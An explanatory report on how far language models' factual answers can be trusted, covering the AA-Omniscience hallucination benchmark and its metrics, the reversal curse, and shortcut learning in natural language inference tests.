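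In long answers and conversations, the hallucination rate depends heavily on whether testers count false statements or answers that contain at least one. Suppose 2% of a model's statements are false, independently of each other. The same model then has a 33% chance of making at least one false statement in a 20-statement answer, and a 98% chance in a conversation with ten such answers. In a real conversation, the errors are unlikely to be independent.

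A model that uses a search engine can search for the wrong thing, choose a poor page or misread a good one. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Testers also have to decide whether to check the answer, the source cited for it, or both. Voss describes an October 2026 study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which the three lowest-ranked platforms gave faulty citations more often than false answers. A closed-book rate, which is measured without search, can't show whether search makes answers reliable.

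### How AA-Omniscience works

The original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used a program built on GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources and to revise or remove the bad ones. For example, when the program revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", it specified that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020, so that only one answer was possible.

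The model is instructed to give only the answer, and to say clearly if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model then compares the reply with the answer key and grades it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the key gives the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, as 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

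If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $d$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined questions, the three main figures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+d}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+d},$$

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+d}.$$

The hallucination rate is the percentage of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't get right. A rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of its answers are false. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

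In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

As of 1 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The makers could therefore advertise the top model on each measure as the best overall, or close to it, by choosing which figure to publicize.

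### How often a given answer is right

Someone reading a model's answer needs to know how often the model is right when it does answer. They can calculate this rate from any two of the three published figures, none of which gives it directly.

Let $a$ be the accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate, both written as fractions. The model gets a share $a$ of all questions right. Of the remaining $1-a$, it answers a share $h$ wrongly, so it is wrong on $(1-a)h$ of all questions. Leaving partially correct answers aside, the share of given answers that are right is

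$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)h}.$$

Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of questions correctly, so $a$ is 0.68. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it answers about 68 − 46 = 22% of questions incorrectly. When it does give an answer, it is therefore right 0.68/(0.68 + 0.22), or about 76%, of the time.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the known figures are the net score of 54 and the rate of 11%. Setting $a-(1-a)h$ equal to 0.54 and solving for $a$ gives

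$$a = \frac{0.54+0.11}{1+0.11} \approx 0.59.$$

The model is wrong on about 4.6% of all questions, and about 93% of its answers are right.

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 586 |
| Wrong | 220 | 46 |
| Partially correct or declined | 100 | 368 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 76% | 93% |

All the figures in the table except Claude's accuracy and Gemini's hallucination rate are calculated from rounded numbers. Rounding could change the last row by up to about one percentage point. Partially correct answers could matter more. If they made up 3% of Gemini 4 Carbon's responses and a reader counted them as not right, the share would fall from 93% to 89%.

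The model that answers the most questions correctly is therefore not always the one whose answers are safest to use. On these questions, about one in four of Claude Fable 5.1's answers is wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Claude's higher accuracy also doesn't prove that it has learned more facts, since a model that attempts more questions will get some right by luck. If Gemini attempted the questions it leaves unanswered and got about a quarter of them right, it would match Claude's accuracy.

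A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee safe answers either. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest rate in the test, 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort had 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of questions right, and GPT-5 got 39%. By the formula, about 42% of Haiku's answers were right and about 44% of GPT-5's, so Haiku's answers were no safer. Haiku guessed far less often, but it also had far fewer right answers to set against its wrong ones. (These models are now out of date, as are their scores.)

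The same arithmetic may explain the 4.2% that Voss reported. Gemini 4 Carbon's wrong answers made up 11% of the questions it didn't get right, about 4.6% of all questions, and about 7% of the questions it answered. A writer could loosely call any of these its hallucination rate. Voss's figure is close to the 4.6%, but also to the 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so Voss may have used a different denominator or the wrong model. A real revision is also possible, since Voss dates the figure to an update on 7 November, but unless Artificial Analysis confirms it, the 11% is the better figure to use.

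The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls the model "the least likely to hallucinate." The article bases this on the net score, where Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, but a model can lead on net score by recalling more facts as well as by guessing less. Gemini 4 Carbon came second to Argon on the hallucination rate itself.

These rankings change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first on that firm's index of general ability. AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of the index, so ranking first doesn't show how often the model's answers are wrong.

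### Hard questions and uncertain marking

The 76% for Claude Fable 5.1 is the share of its answers that were right on this benchmark, whose questions are unusually hard. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. Version 1.1 then removed the ones that had become easy. Suppose that someone asks more ordinary questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and that Claude gets 95% of them right and still answers 69% of the rest wrongly. More than 96% of the answers it gives would then be right. On questions more obscure than those in the benchmark, the share could be well below 76%.

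The best-scoring model also varies by field. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. All the questions were in English, and many of the sources came from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. A lawyer in Warsaw can't learn much from the overall score about how reliably a model answers questions on Polish law.

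The benchmark also includes an instruction to admit ignorance, which few people put in their own questions. Naboulsi's experiments with citations showed that the wording of a request can strongly affect how much a model invents, so a model may well decline less often in a chat than on the benchmark.

Some of the "wrong" answers may be right. Artificial Analysis corrected faulty questions for version 1.1, but a set of 3,000 questions probably still contains some. Errors in the answer key distort the scores of careful models most. If 1% of the keys were wrong and a model gave the true answer each time, 10 correct answers in every 1,000 would be marked wrong. Those 10 would make up about 5% of Claude Fable 5.1's 220 apparent errors and about 22% of Gemini 4 Carbon's 46.

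Using a model to grade answers adds further errors. Jackson and colleagues picked a grader that agreed well with human graders, but its original instructions are sometimes inconsistent. They require a number to be right to the last significant figure of the answer key, yet accept 1.75 metres where the key has 1.73. They also count "100.2 million" as correct where the key has 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct where the key has 28, for giving more detail than necessary.

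The grading of hedged answers matters more to a reader. In one example, a model answers that it doesn't know who first proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the grading instructions count the response as not attempted because of the disclaimer. By the same rule, a model that named two wrong people after such a disclaimer would also avoid a penalty, although a hurried reader might believe one of the names.

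In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader for AA-Omniscience and two other tests to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Most models' scores on the general index changed by less than a point, although one gained 2.7. This suggests the choice of grader has a small effect overall, but the company changed several things at once and reported only the combined result, which doesn't show how much any hallucination rate changed.

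Close scores can also differ by chance. With 3,000 questions, an accuracy of 68% has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, and a net score has a somewhat wider margin. The gap between 54 and 46 is probably real, but the gap between Claude Opus 5.5's 48 and Claude Fable 5.1's 46 is too small to act on.

A developer could also raise a model's score by training it on the test questions, so Artificial Analysis keeps most of them private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' results on the public and private questions and found them almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. This shows that the two sets are equally hard, but developers had had little chance to train on the newly published questions by then, so it doesn't rule out later training on them. Keeping questions private also doesn't stop a developer from training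 a model to decline short factual questions in this format, which could lower its hallucination rate on the benchmark without making it any more careful in a long report.

### What a cautious model costs

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% but would be useless. Its net score would be 0, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. No real model came close to declining every question, though the most cautious one attempted only 42% of them. A net score of 0 is now far from the top, but a model can still achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer, so the rate should always be read together with the accuracy.

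Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so its net score can't be above 46. By the same calculation as before, its accuracy is at most about 48%. At that level, about 96% of its answers would be right, but it would leave roughly half of all questions without a full answer. If its accuracy were below about 35%, its answers would be less reliable than Gemini 4 Carbon's despite the lower rate.

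The value of a model's caution depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, this penalty means a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, so it could follow the rule perfectly and still give many wrong answers.

Jackson and colleagues mention that a future version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 would then score about 57 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 56, practically a tie. With a three-point penalty, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, Claude would drop to about 2 and Gemini to about 45. Gemini comes out ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer is a little more than half the credit for a right one.

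A wrong answer does little harm to someone who is looking for leads and will check each one, so they may prefer the model that attempts more questions. Someone who would put the answer straight into a contract or a patient's notes should prefer the model that declines more often, and look up the questions it doesn't answer. Even then, about one in fourteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers will be wrong if the questions are as hard as those in the benchmark.

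## Asking for a fact in the other direction: the reversal curse

A model that recalls a fact when asked one way may fail when the question is reversed. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it didn't name him. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer correctly when asked what B is. Current models do much better on well-known facts, but the problem still matters to anyone who takes a model's failure to give an answer as a sign that something isn't true.

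### Invented people and real celebrities

A clean test needs facts that are known to appear in only one order in a model's training data. Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent people and descriptions of them, then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on a small set of texts about these people. The texts put the name first for 30 of the people, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description first for another 30, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order.

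| Order in training | Right answers, same order | Right answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is lower partly because it's harder to match a description word for word than a name.)

When asked in the reverse direction, from description to name, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the same set. The results did not improve when the researchers tried more data, different training settings and models from Meta's Llama family. They also did not improve when the researchers added a third group of people whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

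Another test used real facts. When asked for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity at least once in ten tries for only 33% of the pairs, although it had recalled all of them in the other direction.

This second test is less controlled, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4 had read in training. OpenAI may also have trained it to avoid giving out information about private individuals. Llama models without any such training were also much better at naming someone's parent than someone's child, so privacy training probably isn't the whole explanation. All these models are now out of date.

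If "A is B" is in the prompt, a model can usually infer "B is A", so these results don't show that models can't understand the implication. The failures occur with facts that the model has to recall from training.

A fair test also has to reverse the relation properly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" isn't always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, a dog is a mammal, but a model is not wrong if it fails to infer that a mammal is a dog. The right inverse of "A's mother is B" is "B's child is A", though B may have other children.

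### Why the order matters

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it. In the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", it learns to predict the description from the name. It also learns to predict the name, but no text comes before the name, so the sentence doesn't train the model to predict the name from the description. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), training on such sentences raises the probability of B (the description) given A (the name), with no guarantee about the probability of A given B.

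In probability theory the two are connected. If $A'$ runs over all the people the description might fit, then

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A)\,P(B \mid A)}{\sum_{A'} P(A')\,P(B \mid A')}.$$

A system with all the quantities on the right-hand side could work out the left-hand side by checking how well the description fits each person. A model that answers directly doesn't do this, and the training sentence didn't make Tereshkova's name more likely after "the first woman to travel to space was". Similarly, a phone book sorted by name contains the owner of every number, but a reader has to go through the whole book to find who owns a particular one.

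Lv and colleagues tested this explanation on GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. They trained two sizes of the model on facts about invented people, always putting the name first, and then asked for the name. Both sizes got 0% right after next-token training, but after blank-filling training the smaller got 88% and the larger 74%. The models and facts were the same, so the difference must come from the training method.

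The problem is hard to see with common facts, because the training text states them in both orders and the model can learn each order separately. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that more training text won't solve it, since many facts appear only once or a few times however much text there is. Suppose each mention of a fact has an 80% chance of putting the name first, independently of the others. The chance that the text never gives the other order is then 80% for a fact mentioned once, 51% for one mentioned three times and about 1% for one mentioned twenty times.

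A fact can be rare in this sense even if it concerns someone famous. Many pages discuss Tom Cruise, but few start from his mother. Song lyrics are another example, because people nearly always write them in the order they sing them. In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 about two neighbouring lines of the US national anthem. It correctly gave the second line when asked what follows the first, but gave a wrong line when asked what comes before the second.

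### One stored fact or two

A model that can't produce the reversed answer may still pick it from a list. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six small open chat models on facts about the same kind of invented people. For people whose names had come first in training, the models scored between 0.3 and 3.9 out of 100 when they had to supply the name from the description. When choosing among four names, they were right 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

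Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned that the name and the description belong together but couldn't recall the fact backwards. A simpler reading is that a model given four names can start from each name and check whether the description fits, which is the direction it learned. It can then pick the right option without having stored anything in reverse.

The results for the other group of people, whose descriptions had come first in training, fit this reading. The models could supply these people's names directly, with scores of 85 to 94, but did no better than chance (22% to 31%) when the same question came with four options. The researchers asked some of the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing. These models usually started from one of the names in the question, but they had never learned to get from these people's names to their descriptions.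 One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, although the correct answer, Uriah Hawthorne, was also on the list. A user who turns an open question into a multiple-choice one may therefore get a worse answer.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) ask what changes inside a model when a different way of training removes the reversal curse. They hid parts of sentences and trained models to fill them in. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to 45% in a version of Google's Gemma 3. BERT, an older and much smaller model that reads text in both directions, got 86%.

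They then repeated the training but never hid the name at the start of the sentence, so the models never had to predict it. Accuracy on the reversed questions dropped to 0% on this set of facts and on two others. The models could answer a reversed question only if training had required them to predict that name from the words after it, so they evidently hadn't worked out the reverse from the forward fact.

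Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity when recalling a fact forwards and backwards. If a model stored a single fact that it could recall in both directions, the two patterns of activity should be more alike than those for unrelated facts, or at least differ in a consistent way. They found neither. In the Gemma model, a simple classifier given the difference between two patterns couldn't tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though the classifier would have missed a more complicated link between them.

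These are small models, and large ones may store facts differently. But if large models also store the two directions of a fact separately, a right answer in one direction mainly shows that the model can recall the fact in that direction. It makes a right answer in the other direction more likely only because the facts a model can recall tend to be ones that many people have written about, in both orders.

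### Remedies in training

The most direct remedy is to train on text in both directions. Golovneva and colleagues cut each text into random pieces, reversed the order of the pieces, and trained models on both the original and reordered versions. For invented people whose names came before their descriptions in the original text, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 0% to 99% accuracy on reversed questions. Its accuracy rose from 4% to 70% when it had to produce a whole description from a name.

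The gains were much smaller for real facts. The researchers pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, some of it backwards, and asked it to name celebrities given their parents. It found the right celebrity within ten tries in 10.4% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computation on forward text alone. In another experiment, with invented biographies, reverse training let a model name about 99% of people from their full details, but almost none from the date of birth alone.

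Another method uses models' ability to reverse a statement in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave a model its training texts as a prompt, had it write out what followed from them, and then trained it on these restatements as well as the original texts. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested a version on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It helped with reversed questions about facts the model had restated, though probably because some restatements were identical to the test questions. It did not help with a second set of facts, which the model had learned but not restated. A developer would therefore have to apply the method to every text that matters.

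Changes to the training data might achieve more with fewer resources. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a data recipe that raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from nearly zero to 50%. They also prove that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the curse with this recipe. So next-token prediction doesn't rule out reversal in principle, although it does little to encourage it.

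Masked diffusion models make a more radical change by not writing from left to right. They start with hidden tokens and fill them in, not necessarily in order. In training they predict early words from later ones and later words from earlier ones, the kind of practice that helped GLM and BERT. The well-known chat assistants write from left to right, so their users still have to allow for the reversal curse.

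### How current models do

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and wrote questions about each fact in both directions. For example, one question asks which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and another asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with those three musicians. The direct question asks for whatever comes second in the Wikipedia text, and the reverse question asks for whatever comes first.

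The researchers first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text up to the missing words. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models passed this check for at least 95% of the facts. With reasoning off, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning added about 12 points to the first figure and 19 to the second, which cut the gap from nine points to two. Without reasoning, all of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

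A nine-point gap is much milder than GPT-3's near-total failure, but the two tests measure different things. A fact that appears in one order in a Wikipedia article may well appear in the other order on another page, and the models were probably trained on both. The researchers also added details to some reverse questions so that each had only one right answer, which may have made those questions easier. The gap is likely to be much larger for facts that appear in only one order in a model's training data.

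Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented people from the original experiments. They then gave it descriptions and asked for the names, which had always come before the descriptions in training. Without reasoning, it failed even with 16 attempts. After they trained it to reason about what it had stored, it got some names right, but seldom on the first attempt, and it did much worse than when all the facts were in its prompt.

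Its chain of thought shows how it found them. Asked for a record-breaking free-diver, it recalled Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and rejected that name, then did the same with Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and continued through the list. This method works only if the right name comes up and the model then recalls that person's description correctly. Here there were 120 names, and the researchers had given the model extra training in producing them. A model asked about a real person would have far more names to consider.

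The two studies suggest that a recent model with reasoning on will usually answer a reversed question correctly if the subject is well documented, but may well fail if it is obscure. Obscure facts are harder to recall even in the easier direction. With reasoning off, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited fifth. There doesn't seem to be a controlled test of reversal in the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

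Asking the model to reason is therefore worthwhile, even for a simple factual question. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't make the best use of reasoning by default when they recall facts, and that telling them to think step by step helps. But Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false. If the interface shows the chain of thought, an error in it is a good reason to distrust the answer.

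### What a model's silence is worth

Suppose that a bank employee has to find out whether a new customer, Marta Keller, is the daughter of a government minister, Tomas Keller. (Both are invented.) From the surname and the home town, she puts the chance at 50%. She asks a model who Marta Keller's father is, and it replies that it has no information about her. (It might also invent a father, for the reasons given earlier.)

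How much this reply should change her mind depends on how likely the model was to make the connection if it was real. Suppose that when two people are related in this way, the model identifies the relationship 90% of the time when asked about the minister's children, but only 30% of the time when asked about the daughter's father. When they aren't related, it wrongly connects them 5% of the time with either question. In 1,000 cases like this one, 500 of the customers would be ministers' daughters.

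| | Question about the minister's children | Question about the customer's father |
|---|---|---|
| Related, but the model doesn't say so | 50 | 350 |
| Not related, and the model doesn't connect them | 475 | 475 |
| Chance that they are related, given the silence | 50 in 525, about 10% | 350 in 825, about 42% |

If the employee had asked about the minister's children and Marta's name hadn't come up, she could have lowered her estimate from 50% to about 10%. Asking about Marta's father only lowered it to about 42%. Most people in her position would ask about the father, though, because the customer's name is the one they have.

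A positive answer would have been much stronger evidence. If the model had named Tomas Keller when asked about Marta's father, the chance that they are related would have risen to about 86% (150 cases in 175). A model that often fails to recall a fact can still provide useful evidence when it does recall one, provided it rarely makes such facts up.

The 90% and 30% are only illustrations. For a well-documented family, a current model with reasoning on might do about equally well in both directions. For a family mentioned once in one local newspaper, it might make the connection only 5% of the time in either direction, which is no more often than it makes such a connection by mistake. Its failure to make the connection would then leave her estimate unchanged at 50%.

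The same thing happens with other kinds of question. Information leaflets start from a drug and list its side effects. A doctor who asks a model which drugs can cause a rare symptom reverses that order, so if the model leaves a drug out of its answer, that is only weak evidence that the drug doesn't cause the symptom. It is better to ask for the side effects of each drug the patient takes. In general, it helps to start where a text about the subject would start, which is often with the more famous of the two names.

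Asking the same question again is much less useful. If the model can't recall the father from Marta's name, it will probably fail every time, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in its 16 attempts. The employee could instead give it a list of ministers and ask which one is Marta's father, so that it can start from their names. But if the model had not learned who her father is, it might still pick Tomas Keller because of the surname.

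If she has a document that might mention the family, such as a newspaper profile of the minister, she can paste it into the prompt and ask who Marta's father is. The model can then find the connection in the text, and the order of the names matters much less.

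## Checking a judgement: right answers reached by shortcuts

A model doesn't have to recall the contents of a document pasted into the prompt, but it still has to judge what follows from them. Other judgements include whether a review is favourable, whether a scan shows disease and which of two essays is better. A model can get many of these right by using a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training or test data but doesn't make it right. Its answers look fine until it meets cases where the cue points to the wrong answer.

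### How a model learns a shortcut

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the example of a model that learns to sort photographs of birds into land birds and waterbirds. Most of the waterbirds are on or near water, so the model can do well by using the background, but it then misclassifies a land bird in front of a lake. That cue reflects a real pattern, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Other cues come only from how people collected the data. If a photographer signed all the waterbird pictures and nobody signed the others, the signature would predict the label perfectly in that collection and be useless anywhere else.

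Training does little to prevent this, because it rewards the model for predicting the right label, whether or not the model uses the features that make it right. The model may even rely on the cue instead of those features because, according to the survey, cues are often easier to learn and sometimes predict the label better within the training data. A large model can also memorise the few examples where the cue gives the wrong label, so it can fit them without learning the features that matter. The survey mentions medical models that relied on details such as which hospital an image came from.

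In text, many of the cues come from the people who write the examples. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traces how this happened in SNLI, a large set of examples for teaching models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers received a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three others, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction).

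The instructions gave an example in which the premise was that two dogs are running through a field, and the three hypotheses were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Many workers seem to have copied these patterns. Their entailed sentences often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog", and their neutral ones often added a purpose. For contradictions, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. A model can learn to predict the label from the style of the hypothesis, even though these patterns don't make any single example wrong.

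Examples written by a language model can have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained a classifier on SNLI without showing it any premises. The classifier was right on 72% of new SNLI examples and 88% of examples written by GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4's examples contain the same cues more consistently.

### Why an ordinary test misses shortcuts

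Suppose a cue agrees with the right answer on 900 of the 1,000 yes-or-no items in a test. A model that follows only the cue scores 90% but gets all of the other 100 items wrong. On items where the cue agrees with the right answer only half the time, it scores 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Another model, which reads each item properly and is right 90% of the time whatever the cue indicates, would also score 90% on the original test.

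| | Original test | The 100 items where the cue misleads | Cue agrees half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the cue | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Reads each item, with 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Most models are somewhere in between. If $a$ is a model's accuracy where the cue agrees with the answer, $b$ its accuracy where the cue misleads, and $q$ the share of items where the cue agrees, then its overall accuracy is

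$$qa + (1-q)b.$$

When $q$ is close to 1, $b$ hardly affects the score, so a high score is poor evidence about $b$.

A test is in-distribution if its items come from the same source as the training data, so cues and answers go together equally often in both. Shifted data come from a source where cues and answers go together differently. Developers often train a model on 80% of a dataset and test it on the remaining 20%. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out that this can't reveal a shortcut, because the cue is equally common in both parts. In that study, models for detecting fake news and sarcasm used text length as a cue, and the paper recommended also testing them on a separately collected dataset.

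A user's own cases nearly always differ somewhat from those used to test the model. A published accuracy figure therefore applies to the user's cases only if the model didn't rely on cues that those cases lack.

### Early experiments: missing premises and word overlap

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires seeing both, but the classifier still got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it got 52% to 54%.

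This shows that the data contain cues, but not that models which also see the premise rely on them. To test that, Gururangan and colleagues called the items that the simple classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard", and scored three leading models on each group. The best got 93.4% of the easy SNLI items right and 72.7% of the hard ones. If it had followed only the same cues as the classifier, it would have got none of the hard ones right, so it must have done more than that. But its overall score of 86.5% gave too favourable a picture of how it would do without the cues. (The hard items may also be harder for other reasons, so the cues may not explain the whole gap.)

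McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a different cue, the overlap between the words of the two sentences. A model that relies on it predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of words from the premise. This is correct for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but wrong if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 pairs with full overlap fit this rule and 261 didn't, so it held about 89% of the time. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis didn't, so a model could learn to label these as contradictions and keep using overlap for everything else.

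They built a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs of sentences that all had this overlap. In half of them the premise entailed the hypothesis, and in the other half it didn't. Four models that had done well on MultiNLI were nearly always right on the first half. On the second half, where guessing would have scored 50%, they mostly scored below 10%. BERT got 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the two people in the premise, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

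BERT could probably have learned the difference, since it did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data also reduced the errors, which suggests they came more from the data than from the models' design.

These are older models, and most were far smaller than today's. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a review of such work, says that the models had to some extent solved the dataset rather than the task. Chat models learn from much more varied text and don't usually train on a single set of labelled pairs, so they might not pick up the same shortcuts.

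### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight chat models on six cues. Their standard set was 3,000 MultiNLI pairs, divided equally among the three labels. They took pairs from HANS for the three cues that are forms of word overlap. For the other three, they altered the standard pairs by adding a negation to the hypothesis, adding repeated phrases such as "red is red", or rewriting the premise in the style of the Bible. None of these changes was meant to affect the right answer.

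GPT-4, the best of the eight models, got 85.6% of the standard set right without examples or written steps. It also correctly judged every HANS pair in which word overlap is misleading, so it evidently avoided the shortcut that led BERT to wrong answers. HANS had been public for years, however, and may have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's accuracy still dropped to 54.3% on the negation set, 67.4% with the repeated phrases and 70.0% with biblical premises.

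A flaw in the test may explain part of the negation result. Yuan and colleagues added one of six phrases at random to each hypothesis, and described all six as always true. Four are, including "and green is not red", but "and history never change" is false on some readings and "and nothing comes from nothing" is a philosophical claim. Adding a doubtful claim to an entailed hypothesis means it is no longer entailed. This could affect about a third of the entailed hypotheses, or 11% of the whole set. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 31 points, so most of the drop needs another explanation. They also found that GPT-4 labelled more pairs as contradictions with the negations added, which is what relying on the cue would produce.

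They also tested whether adding solved examples to the prompt or asking for written steps helps. The next table gives the results for one kind of HANS pair, in which the hypothesis repeats a complete clause from the premise, but the premise doesn't assert that clause. For example, "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" doesn't entail "The actor slept".

| Accuracy where the cue misleads | Question only | Three solved examples | Written steps, no examples |
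|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9% | 48.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 47.2% | 30.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.2% | 9.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 34.9% | 1.6% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.4% | 33.1% | 34.1% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 14.6% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.8% | 12.1% | 41.7% |

With three examples, five of the eight models did worse. The examples were chosen at random from MultiNLI, where overlap usually does mean entailment, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up biases from the examples they see. If so, giving a model three solved cases that all happen to end in approval may teach it to approve. Yuan and colleagues also conclude that writing out steps notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but the evidence for this cue is mixed, since it helped five models and made three worse.

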